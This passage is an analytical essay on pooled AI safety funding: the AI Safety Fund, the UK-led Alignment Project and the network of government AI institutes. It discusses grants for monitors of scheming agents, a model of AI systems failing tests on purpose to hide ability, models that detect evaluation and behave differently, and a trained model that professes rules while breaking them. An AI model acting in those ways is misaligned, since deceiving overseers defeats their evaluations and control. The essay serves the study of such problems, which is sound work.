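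The Forum profiles two of the fund's grantees, both of which built biological benchmarks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, made the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, some with photographs or microscope images. Nemesys Insights made a set of roughly 1,000 prompts about bacterial weapons, organised by the steps an attacker would have to take. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported in June 2025 that both benchmarks were complete, months before the second round of awards, so the first round almost certainly funded them.

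In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) describe a trial of the bacterial benchmark in which they gave its prompts to one model, had people grade the answers, and analysed the risk. They concluded that the benchmark is a workable way to assess quickly how much a model adds to biological risk and where that risk comes from. The abstract identifies the model only as "a sample frontier AI model", so it does not reveal whose product was tested.

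### The eleven grants of 2025

In the second, larger round, the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025, an average of about $473,000. It chose them from over 100 proposals and published their names in December. The table sorts the projects under the four headings used earlier, based on their titles.

| Grantee | Subject | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biological risks | Evaluation |
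| FAR.AI | The "safety-adversary gap" in language models | Evaluation |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven design of experiments | Evaluation |
| Morgan State University | Human performance in cybersecurity with and without AI | Evaluation |
| Nemesys Insights | Benchmark and human study on industrial control systems | Evaluation |
| SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm | Evaluation |
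| University of Illinois | Cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer | Evaluation |
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents | Protective method |
| California Institute of Technology | Detection of proteins that mimic biological threats | Protective method |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of AI agents | Protective method |
| University of Toronto | Sanctions among groups of AI agents | Unclear |

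Seven of the 11 grants (64%) are for evaluation, red-teaming or benchmarks. This is close to the 68% that Barnes found for Open Philanthropy in 2024, although Barnes counted money rather than grants. Judging by their titles, none of the grants is for agent foundations, safety by construction, or the study of a member's conduct, such as how a company tests its models before release or responds to employees who raise concerns.

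The most interesting exception is the grant to Apollo Research for monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers would not approve of while appearing to cooperate. Many researchers once considered scheming speculative, so a fund that avoided every disputed idea might have passed over the project. But several of this fund's members already study scheming themselves. The project also fits the fund's preference for deployed models, because its "black box" monitors judge an agent by its visible inputs and outputs, and an outside group can build them without seeing inside the model.

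The fund supported different protective methods from those suggested in the biosecurity call. No title mentions unlearning or tamper resistance. Perhaps nobody submitted a good proposal on either.

### Whether pooling narrowed the fund

The grants fit the first two parts of the critics' claim, about evaluations and contested agendas. Whether pooling contributed to the narrowing depends on when the narrowing happened.

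The shift toward evaluations probably did not happen when reviewers chose among proposals. Seven of the ten topics in the two security calls were kinds of evaluation, as were seven of the 11 grants, a slightly smaller share. If joint decisions had pulled the portfolio further toward evaluations, the share among grants should have been larger. This check is crude because the topics were examples rather than quotas, the comparison leaves out the call on agents, and the rejected proposals are not public.

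A shortage of researchers with other interests does not seem to explain this. The UK-led Alignment Project, which called for proposals on alignment research, drew more than 800 applications in its first round, according to UK AISI. Those researchers had little reason to apply to a fund that had ruled out their subject.

The four companies may have chosen the fund's scope in 2023 because they wanted outside testers from the beginning, to keep their White House pledge, and found donors who agreed. Drift could also explain the choice, but this explanation is simpler. Any one of the companies might have set up much the same fund alone to keep the pledge.

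The donors are harder to explain in this way. Tallinn also financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose 2025 grants alone came to nearly three times what the AI Safety Fund has ever raised. A donor with another fund like that can put some money into a pool for work that everyone supports and fund everything else alone. The donor's giving as a whole would then be no narrower than the donor's preferences, even though the pool would be. A narrow pool matters more for a foundation with no other AI safety programme, because all of its AI safety money may go to the pool.

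The fund's history also gives little support to the idea that a pool becomes more cautious with each joint decision. Its scope grew between 2023 and 2025 from evaluations and red-teaming to include protective methods. The Forum now plans to spend what is left on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security. "Narrowly-scoped" may just mean small projects with a clear goal, since little money is left. The Forum's annual report calls the fund a $12 million initiative, and the two rounds used $9.2 million, so at most $2.8 million remained before running costs.

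These last grants would be better evidence of the effect of the change in management than the second round is, because the Forum would choose the topics as well as the recipients. As of September 2026, however, the Forum's news page listed no awards from the fund after those of December 2025.

### A funded test that caused alarm

The best reply to the critics is that an evaluation can embarrass the company that paid for it. The rule about deployed models strengthens this reply, because if a grantee shows that a product already on sale would help someone make a weapon, the developer cannot dismiss the product as a prototype.

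The Virology Capabilities Test is the closest the fund has come to this. In April 2025, Chow reported in TIME (*AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*) that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 26.9% to 33.6% between two versions released four months apart. SecureBio's Seth Donoughe, who helped create the test, told TIME that the results made him a "little nervous".

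Two of the experts whom Chow interviewed criticised the industry. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which had worked on the test, said that companies without good safeguards within six months would be reckless. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that self-regulation was not enough and that the law should require such evaluations before a model's release. The grant thus produced evidence for regulating AI developers, even though they had helped to finance the fund.

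The companies, which had received the results from the researchers months earlier, reacted calmly. OpenAI told TIME that it had released its newest models with extra safeguards against biological misuse, and that these had caught 98.7% of unsafe conversations in a thousand hours of red-teaming. Anthropic had reported its models' results on the test in its safety documents but had not proposed specific safeguards in response. Google declined to comment. xAI, which did not belong to the fund, made the most visible change by publishing a risk framework that acknowledged the research and listed safeguards the company might use.

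The fund gave SecureBio a new grant in its second round, to evaluate whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The Forum, whose board consists entirely of developers' employees, announced the grant eight months after the TIME article, and its annual report lists the virology test among its achievements. This is the best evidence in the fund's record against the claim that pooled funds avoid critical research.

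The embarrassment was mild, though, because almost every model the researchers tested beat the virologists, so no one company stood out. A company can also present a high score as a sign of progress, even when the test was meant to measure danger. Results on the test were news in 2025, but by November 2026 they were a routine part of a model's documentation. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published that month, gives the Beam model's result on the test's text-only questions and places it among the highest-performing models on "risk-relevant virology knowledge".

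A less favourable reading of the two repeat grants, to SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, is that they reflect industrial selection. Benchmarks suit developers because they are cheap to run and easy to compare. But two repeat grantees out of 11 are too few to establish a pattern, and SecureBio had a strong record.

### Whether evaluations are uncontroversial

Researchers disagree sharply about what biological evaluations show, so critics who say that pools retreat to evaluations wrongly assume that nobody objects to them. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, examined the tests that companies described when they released their models. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI found that publicly described benchmarks quickly become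 too easy for new models, and that it is uncertain what high scores imply about the real risk.

A laboratory experiment then raised the same doubt. The Forum funded it with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, apparently outside the AI Safety Fund. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together represent the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

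Similar shares of participants completed the three core tasks with language models (5.2%) and with only the internet (6.6%). The clearest sign that the models helped was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, though the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

These results are less reassuring than they sound. The team had expected completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the team pooled all the tasks afterwards, it estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Based on this trial, a very large effect is unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible. The trial also tested models from mid-2025,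 which newer ones have since surpassed.

Hong and colleagues name the Virology Capabilities Test among the benchmarks that may exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner. Novices often cannot spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, as an expert can. The Forum had therefore paid for research that questioned its own fund's best-known product. It probably would not have done this if it only wanted agreement, although the new finding was more comfortable for developers than the old one.

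The trial also shows where a funder could hold back an uncomfortable result. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security had to authorise publication, and the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on it. The Forum had earlier described this board as independent. The funders were consulted on parts of the study's design but had no authority over it. The results came out about six months after the trial ended. Some review is reasonable, since a paper on how novices make viruses could help people who want to cause harm. The bacterial benchmark was also reviewed for hazardous information. There is no sign that anyone used either review to protect a company, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if they had.

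Evaluations can also cost developers money. Many companies have promised to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, and a test result can require them to act on that promise. Epoch AI judged that Anthropic was largely justified, on the evidence available, in activating its stricter AI Safety Level 3 precautions. A developer that funds better tests may therefore delay its own products or make them more expensive to run.

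Evaluations are often controversial once the results are in, but a pool has to agree to fund them before anyone knows the results. Each developer can expect its rivals to face the same test, and all of them need such tests for their own safety policies. But if a study examines how one company reports its failures, that company knows from the start that it is the target. Four developers could easily approve an evaluation and reject such a study without being hostile to criticism in general. On this reasoning, a pool may well fund findings that embarrass its members, but mostly ones that embarrass them all at once, as the virology test did.

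Two of the 2025 grants could be a harder test of this. Faculty AI's project on automated red-teaming and FAR.AI's project on the gap between safety and adversaries seem likely to measure how well safeguards withstand attack, which varies more between companies than their models' knowledge of virology does. A high score on a virology exam can pass for an achievement, but a member would find it much harder to say that of a finding that its safeguards fail and a competitor's do not.

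## The UK-led Alignment Project

Four technology companies also belong to the Alignment Project, but its grants have gone to a very different kind of research from the AI Safety Fund's. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were members when the project launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. OpenAI, Microsoft and four other organisations joined in February 2026, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the new total at £27 million. The project now has 16 named backers.

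| Kind of backer | Names |
|---|---|
| Public or partly public bodies | UK AISI, Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), Australia's AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Philanthropic organisations and investors | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, Safe AI Fund, Schmidt Sciences, Sympatico Ventures |

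OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no figure for Microsoft.

A coalition this large and mixed should be a hard case for contested research, especially if every member has a veto.

### An agenda that starts with theory

The fund supports work on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions they may be attempting, and on alignment, which aims to design systems that do not attempt them. The organisers wrote in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that they had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". A research agenda that its funders think most of the field underrates is almost by definition contested.

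The agenda runs roughly from the most theoretical areas to the most empirical. My Research Connect's grant listing, *AISI Alignment Project*, lists cryptography and complexity theory first and the design of benchmarks much later. Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem needs, and when a weak checker can verify the answer of a much stronger solver. The second question matters if people are to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Learning theory studies when a system trained on some examples will behave well on new ones. Game theory covers systems that respond to incentives and to one another. Cognitive science could help with the mistakes people make when they judge an AI's work.

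Some of the questions are very abstract. For example, UK AISI asks whether researchers can draw a "phase diagram" of training, the way physicists chart when water turns to ice or steam. Two training runs with the same design can produce different models, one harmless and the other deceptive. To tell such outcomes apart, UK AISI suggests tracking quantities from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that studies the shape of the space of possible solutions. The AI Safety Fund would not have funded a proposal for this work.

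*Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad", though its author was less impressed by the original £15 million.

The breadth probably did not come from bargaining among the members. The organisers said some parts of the agenda were more detailed mainly because UK AISI's alignment and control teams, or their collaborators, had worked on them. Many of the alignment questions, for instance, concern debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can find the truth. The agenda therefore reflects the research preferences of one institute's scientists. Two of the fund's seven expert advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, also praised it for seeking provable guarantees, according to UK AISI. The founding members may have commented on the agenda before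 publication, but OpenAI and Microsoft joined months later and had to accept it as it was.

### How the fund chose 60 projects

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) set out the procedure:

1. Applicants submitted a short expression of interest, with no more than 500 words on the problem and how they would solve it.
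2. UK AISI's "research sponsors", who are members of its staff, judged each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. A proposal had to pass all five.
3. Shortlisted applicants had about a month to write a full proposal with help from a research sponsor.
4. A panel that excluded the research sponsors assessed the full proposals, and a board made the final decisions.
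5. Each member of the coalition could also review and score applications by its own criteria.

The fund shortlisted 101 proposals and paid for 60. If UK AISI followed this procedure, its staff made about 700 of the roughly 740 rejections, at a stage where the other members had no stated role. At most 41 of the rejected proposals reached the point where a company or a foreign government could have argued against them. The first cut also looks hasty because the timetable left one week between the deadline and the shortlist, although UK AISI may have taken longer.

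The fifth step is the hardest to interpret because UK AISI did not explain how the board weighed members' private scores. A low score from one member might have counted against a proposal in the board's decision, which would bring the fund closer to giving each member a veto. Or each member might have used its own scores to choose which proposals to pay for, so a proposal that one member disliked could still find money elsewhere.

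Several details fit the second interpretation better. Only some members accepted applications from for-profit companies. UK AISI described the grant agreement as a contract between a host institution and "the funder(s)", and told applicants that publishing conditions would depend on the funding source. CIFAR also seems to have picked its own projects. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four, all at Canadian institutions. CIFAR funds them through its existing research programme at $165,000 each for a year, with a possible second year. The coalition seems to work partly as a shared application form and review service for funders who then pay separately.

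Unlike the AI Safety Fund's security calls, the Alignment Project listed innovation among its criteria, and UK AISI asked for work that went beyond incremental improvements. But UK AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, or between immediate and long-term benefits. It recommended projects of six to 24 months across the Alignment Project as a whole, while the AI Safety Fund allowed no more than 12 months.

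To meet the actionability criterion, proposals needed tangible outputs and a path to practical use, and applicants were to consider how the research fitted "industry or regulatory needs". Since failing one criterion was enough for rejection, a strict reading could have eliminated most pure mathematics, but the grants suggest that reviewers read it generously. Because regulatory needs also count, research that helps a regulator may pass even if it is unwelcome to a developer.

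### Twelve of the grants

Public descriptions of 12 projects give a fair idea of what the fund supports. UK AISI described three when it announced the awards, and Brooks described CIFAR's four. Stanford's Department of Management Science and Engineering described two in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen announced one, as did the Toulouse School of Economics in *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). The last is the work behind *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving funded.

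| Recipient | Subject | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | "Scientist AI", a system meant to be safe by design | Contested agenda |
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Economic rules for AI systems with unknown aims | Contested agenda |
| Benjamin Van Roy | How training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system | Contested agenda |
| Zhijing Jin | Provable guarantees for groups of AI agents | Contested agenda |
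| ELLIS Institute | Models that can tell when someone is testing them | Evaluation |
| Bei Jiang | Estimating the risk of very rare failures | Evaluation |
| John Duchi and colleagues | Data needed to capture honest human preferences | Protective method |
| Linglong Kong | Whether corrective training is a reliable safeguard | Protective method |
| Baines and colleagues | Stress test of a training method that developers use | Critical research |
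| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | A training algorithm with more predictable results | Unclear |
| Yonatan Kahn | Simulated physics data for studying how AI learns | Unclear |
| Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | Economic theory of interactions between people and AI | Unclear |

Two of the 12 are evaluations, or three if the stress test counts as one, compared with seven of the 11 grants in the AI Safety Fund's second round.

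These projects are not a random sample. UK AISI chose its three to show the range of the portfolio, and universities have more reason to issue a press release about a famous economist's project than about another benchmark. The true share of evaluations could easily be higher than in this sample, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near 64%, given the agenda and UK AISI's description of the 60 projects as spanning mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

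Several classifications are also debatable. Kahn's simulated data could serve as a benchmark, since researchers would know the right answer in advance. Silverstein and Ganguli's algorithm borrows from physics so that its results follow a known probability distribution, which they hope to use to steer training toward aligned solutions. Many researchers would find that implausible, but there is no established dispute about it.

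### Scientist AI

LawZero is a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its project aims to make AI safe by restricting the kind of system it is. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it has no aims of its own to pursue by deception. The two components communicate in ordinary language, which people can inspect. A separate part of the system tracks where web information came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can learn that people hold an opinion without adopting it.

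Each of these ideas has a weak point. A model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. A system with little agency may be less useful than an agent, which would give companies that sell agents little reason to switch. Scientist AI is an implicit criticism of those companies, because the project makes most sense if their approach to building AI is wrong. The fund supported it anyway, and UK AISI listed it first among its examples.

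### Economic rules for AI agents

Bergemann and Morris are economists who work on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to reveal what they know. In the classic example, a good auction gets bidders to reveal what an item is worth to them. With Andrew Koh, they have begun to apply this to AI. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a designer who knows neither what an AI system wants nor what it can do. The system can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it cannot fake an ability it lacks.

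In the simplest model, the best action equals a number θ, and the AI has more information about θ than the designer does. If the AI takes action *a*, the designer's payoff is −(*a* − θ)², so the loss grows with the square of the error. The AI's payoff is −(*a* − θ − *b*)², where *b* is its bias. If θ is 10 and *b* is 3, the AI's payoff is highest when it chooses 13, which gives the designer a payoff of −9.

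The designer first evaluates the AI and then decides which actions to permit. Bergemann and colleagues found that the value of the evaluation depends on how ability and bias go together:

- **If more capable systems are less biased**, the designer can do as well as if she knew everything about the AI. She wants to give capable systems more freedom, so they have no reason to hide their ability.
- **If more capable systems are more biased**, evaluation is futile. A capable system would lose freedom by revealing itself, so it pretends to be weak, and the designer can do no better than to permit the same actions for every system.

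The second result is awkward for developers because companies already base deployment decisions partly on evaluations. The paper cites Anthropic, a member of the fund, as an example. The model is too simple to show that any particular company's policy fails, but it does show what such a policy depends on. A theory grant produced that insight more directly than another benchmark would have.

Researchers dispute whether AI systems have preferences at all. Bergemann and colleagues answer that a system whose choices are coherent behaves as if it had preferences, which is how economists usually treat people. This works only as far as the choices are coherent, so a language model that chooses differently when someone rephrases the question does not fit the theory well. The team expects commercial pressure to make future systems more consistent. It describes its examples as deliberately stylised.

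### A definition of catastrophe

Van Roy's project at Stanford aims to build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned AI system that poses a catastrophic risk. Whether training can produce such a system is one of the main disputes in the field. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a paper with funding from UK AISI and the Huxley Foundation, cites both an essay arguing that AI is easy to control and one arguing that catastrophe is the default result of training powerful AI.

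Earlier mathematical work on badly specified goals generally treated every shortfall alike, so an AI system that writes slightly dull emails and one that ruins a country both counted as suboptimal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) separates the two cases using two reference points. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the AI. The orthogonal value is what they would get if events unfolded independently of human preferences.

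The second is usually much worse than the first, because people have spent a long time changing the world to suit themselves. Fields, vaccines and sewers exist because people wanted them, and a process indifferent to human wishes would preserve them only by chance. Under this definition, a catastrophe is the loss of benefits that people have already secured. The definition is precise enough for theorems, but it leaves open how likely a catastrophe is. Nobody could turn it into a product feature or a safety test in the near future.

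These three projects are strong evidence against the second part of the critics' claim, that pools avoid contested agendas. They are weaker evidence against the suspicion behind it, that members of a pool want to avoid trouble. Even quite speculative theory can be work that nobody objects to. A developer has little reason to object to a definition of catastrophe, because a theorem about AI in general cannot embarrass a particular company. The critics may have been right about the members' motive but misjudged which research causes trouble.

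### OpenAI's reasons for giving

OpenAI says its contribution did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. The timing supports this, because the agenda had been public since July 2025 and reviewers were due to finish in November. When OpenAI announced its gift the following February, it said the money would fund more projects that had already passed review. OpenAI may have talked to UK AISI before the announcement, but it could hardly have narrowed an agenda that applicants had been using for months.

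Influence over later rounds would be harder to rule out, because a company supplied a fifth of the money and the organisers would want it to give again.

OpenAI explained its contribution by arguing that developers have an advantage in research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, but not in many other kinds of inquiry. It concludes that outsiders should pursue conceptual and "blue-sky" ideas, including ones that fit no company's plans. Today's dominant methods might stop working as AI improves, and the field would then need research that did not share their assumptions.

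This is a good argument for the Alignment Project's portfolio. If several groups depend on the same mistaken assumption, they all fail, so a tenth group using a popular method is worth less than the first group using another. But the division of labour is also convenient for OpenAI, since it would leave most research on the newest models to the companies that make them. A developer could sincerely want outsiders to do more theory and still prefer that they not examine its products closely.

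The fund does not fully follow that division. Its grantees can get credits for companies' model APIs as well as cloud computing, and Transformer reported at the launch that Anthropic would provide computing resources alongside Amazon. Grantees can therefore test commercial models, although API credits normally don't let them examine a model's internal workings.

### Advisers with other roles

Two of the fund's advisers have conflicts of interest. Bengio founded LawZero, which received a grant from the fund. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the board of OpenAI, which became one of the fund's largest known donors.

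UK AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. It also kept research sponsors off the final panel, so that nobody who had helped with a proposal would judge it. Both precautions are sensible, but neither was designed for advisers. UK AISI describes the advisers' role as guiding the fund's direction and research focus, which suggests that they did not choose grants. It has not said whether Bengio stayed out of discussions about LawZero or safety by design in general.

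The official announcements also could have been more candid. When UK AISI announced the grant, it named Bengio as LawZero's founder but did not mention that he advised the fund. The government's press release about OpenAI's gift listed Kolter among the advisers but gave only his university post, not his seat on OpenAI's board. Neither fact was secret, and Transformer had already reported Kolter's board seat in July 2025.

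These ties probably did not make the fund more cautious. Bengio's presence would probably help an unconventional approach to safety. Kolter was an adviser for seven months before OpenAI contributed anything, and during that time the fund was selecting highly theoretical work. Conflicts of interest can bias a portfolio without narrowing it, and a pool with well-connected advisers may be more prone to bias than to narrowing.

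### Research that members might not like

The clearest example of critical research is the paper in which Baines and colleagues tested alignment midtraining, a method that fund members Anthropic and OpenAI both use in some form. A developer trains a model on ordinary text, then on documents about how it should behave, and only then teaches it to act as an assistant. Developers hope the model will learn general principles and apply them in situations that nobody demonstrated.

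The team invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. After training a model on 190 million tokens (fragments of words) about the charter, the team showed it 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. It then tested the model on cases where they led to different choices.

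The model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, the figure dropped to 13%. In conversation, this second model could still describe the charter and expressed support for it about as often as the first did, so talking to the two models would not have revealed the difference.

The method also had trouble with rules that the examples left out. In one experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the seven rules. Midtraining on the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Baines and colleagues concluded that there is too little public evidence to be confident that the method can solve the core difficulties of aligning powerful AI, and called for more transparency about how companies use it.

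This finding weakens a safety argument that two members might want to make, and it came out while both were still backing the fund. The criticism is still fairly gentle, because the team used models from other companies and an artificial task, and warned that its version of the method might not match what developers do. A developer can reply that its own version works better, although it would have to publish details to convince anyone. Coefficient Giving also supported the work, so the result can't be credited to the pool alone.

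The ELLIS Institute's project could be uncomfortable for AI developers. Its two-year grant pays for five researchers to study models that detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Developers publish safety test results when they release a model, so evidence that their models recognise the tests would cast doubt on those results. The institute plans to release its benchmarks and methods openly.

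None of the 12 projects examines how a particular company behaves, such as whether it reports incidents or keeps its safety commitments. The rules leave more room for this than the AI Safety Fund's did, since UK AISI welcomed governance and policy studies that served the Alignment Project's research priorities. A determined applicant could have argued that a study of incident reporting would reduce the risk from misaligned AI, as the rules required, but UK AISI did not invite such studies in its agenda.

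The ban on spending grants on lobbying is a minor obstacle. It covers hiring lobbyists or using staff to lobby, and such restrictions are common in British government grants. A researcher could still publish a paper supporting stricter regulation.

The publication terms are more worrying. At a webinar in August 2025, applicants asked whether the funders would have to approve their publications. UK AISI answered that this would depend on the project and the source of the money, and that grantees should clarify any requirements with the funder before releasing results. Projects with venture capital might face further limits to protect commercial information. Some limits are reasonable, but the fund did not offer the firm promise an academic would want before deciding whether to study a member's product.

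The payment schedule gives the funders some further leverage. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on agreed milestones, so researchers who report an awkward interim result are still waiting to be paid. There is no sign in the published papers that a funder has used this leverage to suppress anything.

### Scale and the missing second round

The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift. That is three times Open Philanthropy's roughly $12 million for technical alignment and oversight in 2024, and nearly four times what the AI Safety Fund awarded across its two rounds. The project was briefly one of the world's largest funders of the kinds of research it covers.

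The comparison somewhat overstates the pool's relative size. Many of its projects can last up to two years, so the annual figure may be closer to $18 million. Open Philanthropy's figure covers one category of grants in one year. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, gave more than ten times the pool's total to AI safety as a whole in 2025. ARIA, a member of the pool, has put more than twice the pool's total into its own Safeguarded AI programme.

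Pooling made it easy to add money quickly. The average grant was about £450,000, so the original £15 million would have paid for around 33 projects. The £12 million added later covered about 27 more, and the new members did not have to write a call, find reviewers or read 800 applications. OpenAI said it chose the fund partly because UK AISI already had a grant-making process under way and many reviewed proposals. A lone funder with the same shortlist would have had to turn good applicants away or spend months looking for partners.

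When the fund announced its first awards in February 2026, both UK AISI and the government promised that a second round would open that summer. UK AISI repeated the plan in *Our priority research areas*. By August, however, UK AISI said on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, without giving a reason.

The most likely explanation is a lack of money, because UK AISI now describes the whole £27 million as awarded in the first round, and a second would need new contributions from members who had only just paid. A pool without an endowment has to persuade its members to contribute each time, whereas a foundation with one can commit to several years of grants by itself. UK AISI may also have lacked staff to run another round while supervising 60 projects, or its priorities may have changed, but nothing indicates that a member objected to the research.

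UK AISI still expects to offer other academic grants. Its earlier Challenge Fund gives some idea of what it supports without a coalition of this kind. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, that fund opened in March 2025 with awards of £50,000 to £200,000 and concentrated on four security problems, in fields such as cyberattacks and misuse. Four months later, UK AISI launched a larger, more theoretical programme with partners. The two programmes may simply have had different purposes, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that taking on partners narrowed UK AISI's funding. The pool may not open again, which is a greater problem for theorists who missed the first round.

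## The international network of government AI institutes

Governments can also agree on what to study without sharing a fund. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some of these governments also back the Alignment Project. In the network, however, each member decides separately what to fund, though members agree on priorities and run tests together. No developer is a member, so the network gives some idea of what governments choose when companies have no formal say.

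The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed four priorities: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The members qualified all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so they committed themselves to very little.

### Money for research on synthetic content

At the launch, the network announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic text, images, audio and video. NIST (2024), the standards agency that houses the American institute, listed the pledges in a fact sheet.

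| Funder | Pledge |
|---|---|
| USAID, the American foreign aid agency | $3.8 million in one fiscal year |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

The pledges add up to $11.27 million counting one year of South Korea's money and $16.67 million counting all four years. Only three of the ten members pledged anything. USAID's share also had to cover training and the use of AI in the countries where the agency worked, so only part of it was for research.

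The funders did not combine their money. For example, South Korea planned to spend its share through its own institute, and the AI Safety Fund's third call covered synthetic content, presumably because of the fund's pledge.

Synthetic content probably came first because the United States hosted the launch and chaired the network. A month before the launch, the US AI Safety Institute's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content* (2024) had called the topic a priority and asked public and private funders to support it. The topic was also hard to oppose, so it fits the idea of a lowest common denominator quite well. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025) notes "broad agreement" that AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images are unacceptable.

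The agenda itself is less cautious. It notes that well-resourced companies do much of the work on safeguards, and calls for more independent academic research. It proposes ways to check whether someone has secretly removed a model's safeguards. It also includes the question of whether efforts to label AI content could deepen existing digital divides. However, the members found "little consensus on what research areas to prioritise" and left their four areas unranked, whereas a fund with limited money would have to rank them.

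Australia and Canada led work on the final agenda, which nine of the ten members supported when it came out in July 2025. The exception was the United States, which had promoted the topic only eight months earlier. The other members could go ahead without it, partly because the agenda was not binding.

### What the joint tests covered

The network has published three joint testing exercises. In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, multilingual ability and "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model adds claims that the text it was given does not support. They found that even small differences in method could affect the results.

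The second exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and safety in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) has separate chapters on nine languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of each member's role in the tests, reports that in Kiswahili, models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of a set of harmful instructions.

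In their third joint exercise, in July 2025, the institutes tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, the institutes tested two models as agents in nine languages and used two other models as judges. People then annotated the results. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The United States did not take part. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no later joint exercise.

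The institutes explain in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) that they were more interested in learning how to test agents than in the models' results. This was reasonable for such a new kind of test, but it also made the exercise unlikely to embarrass a company.

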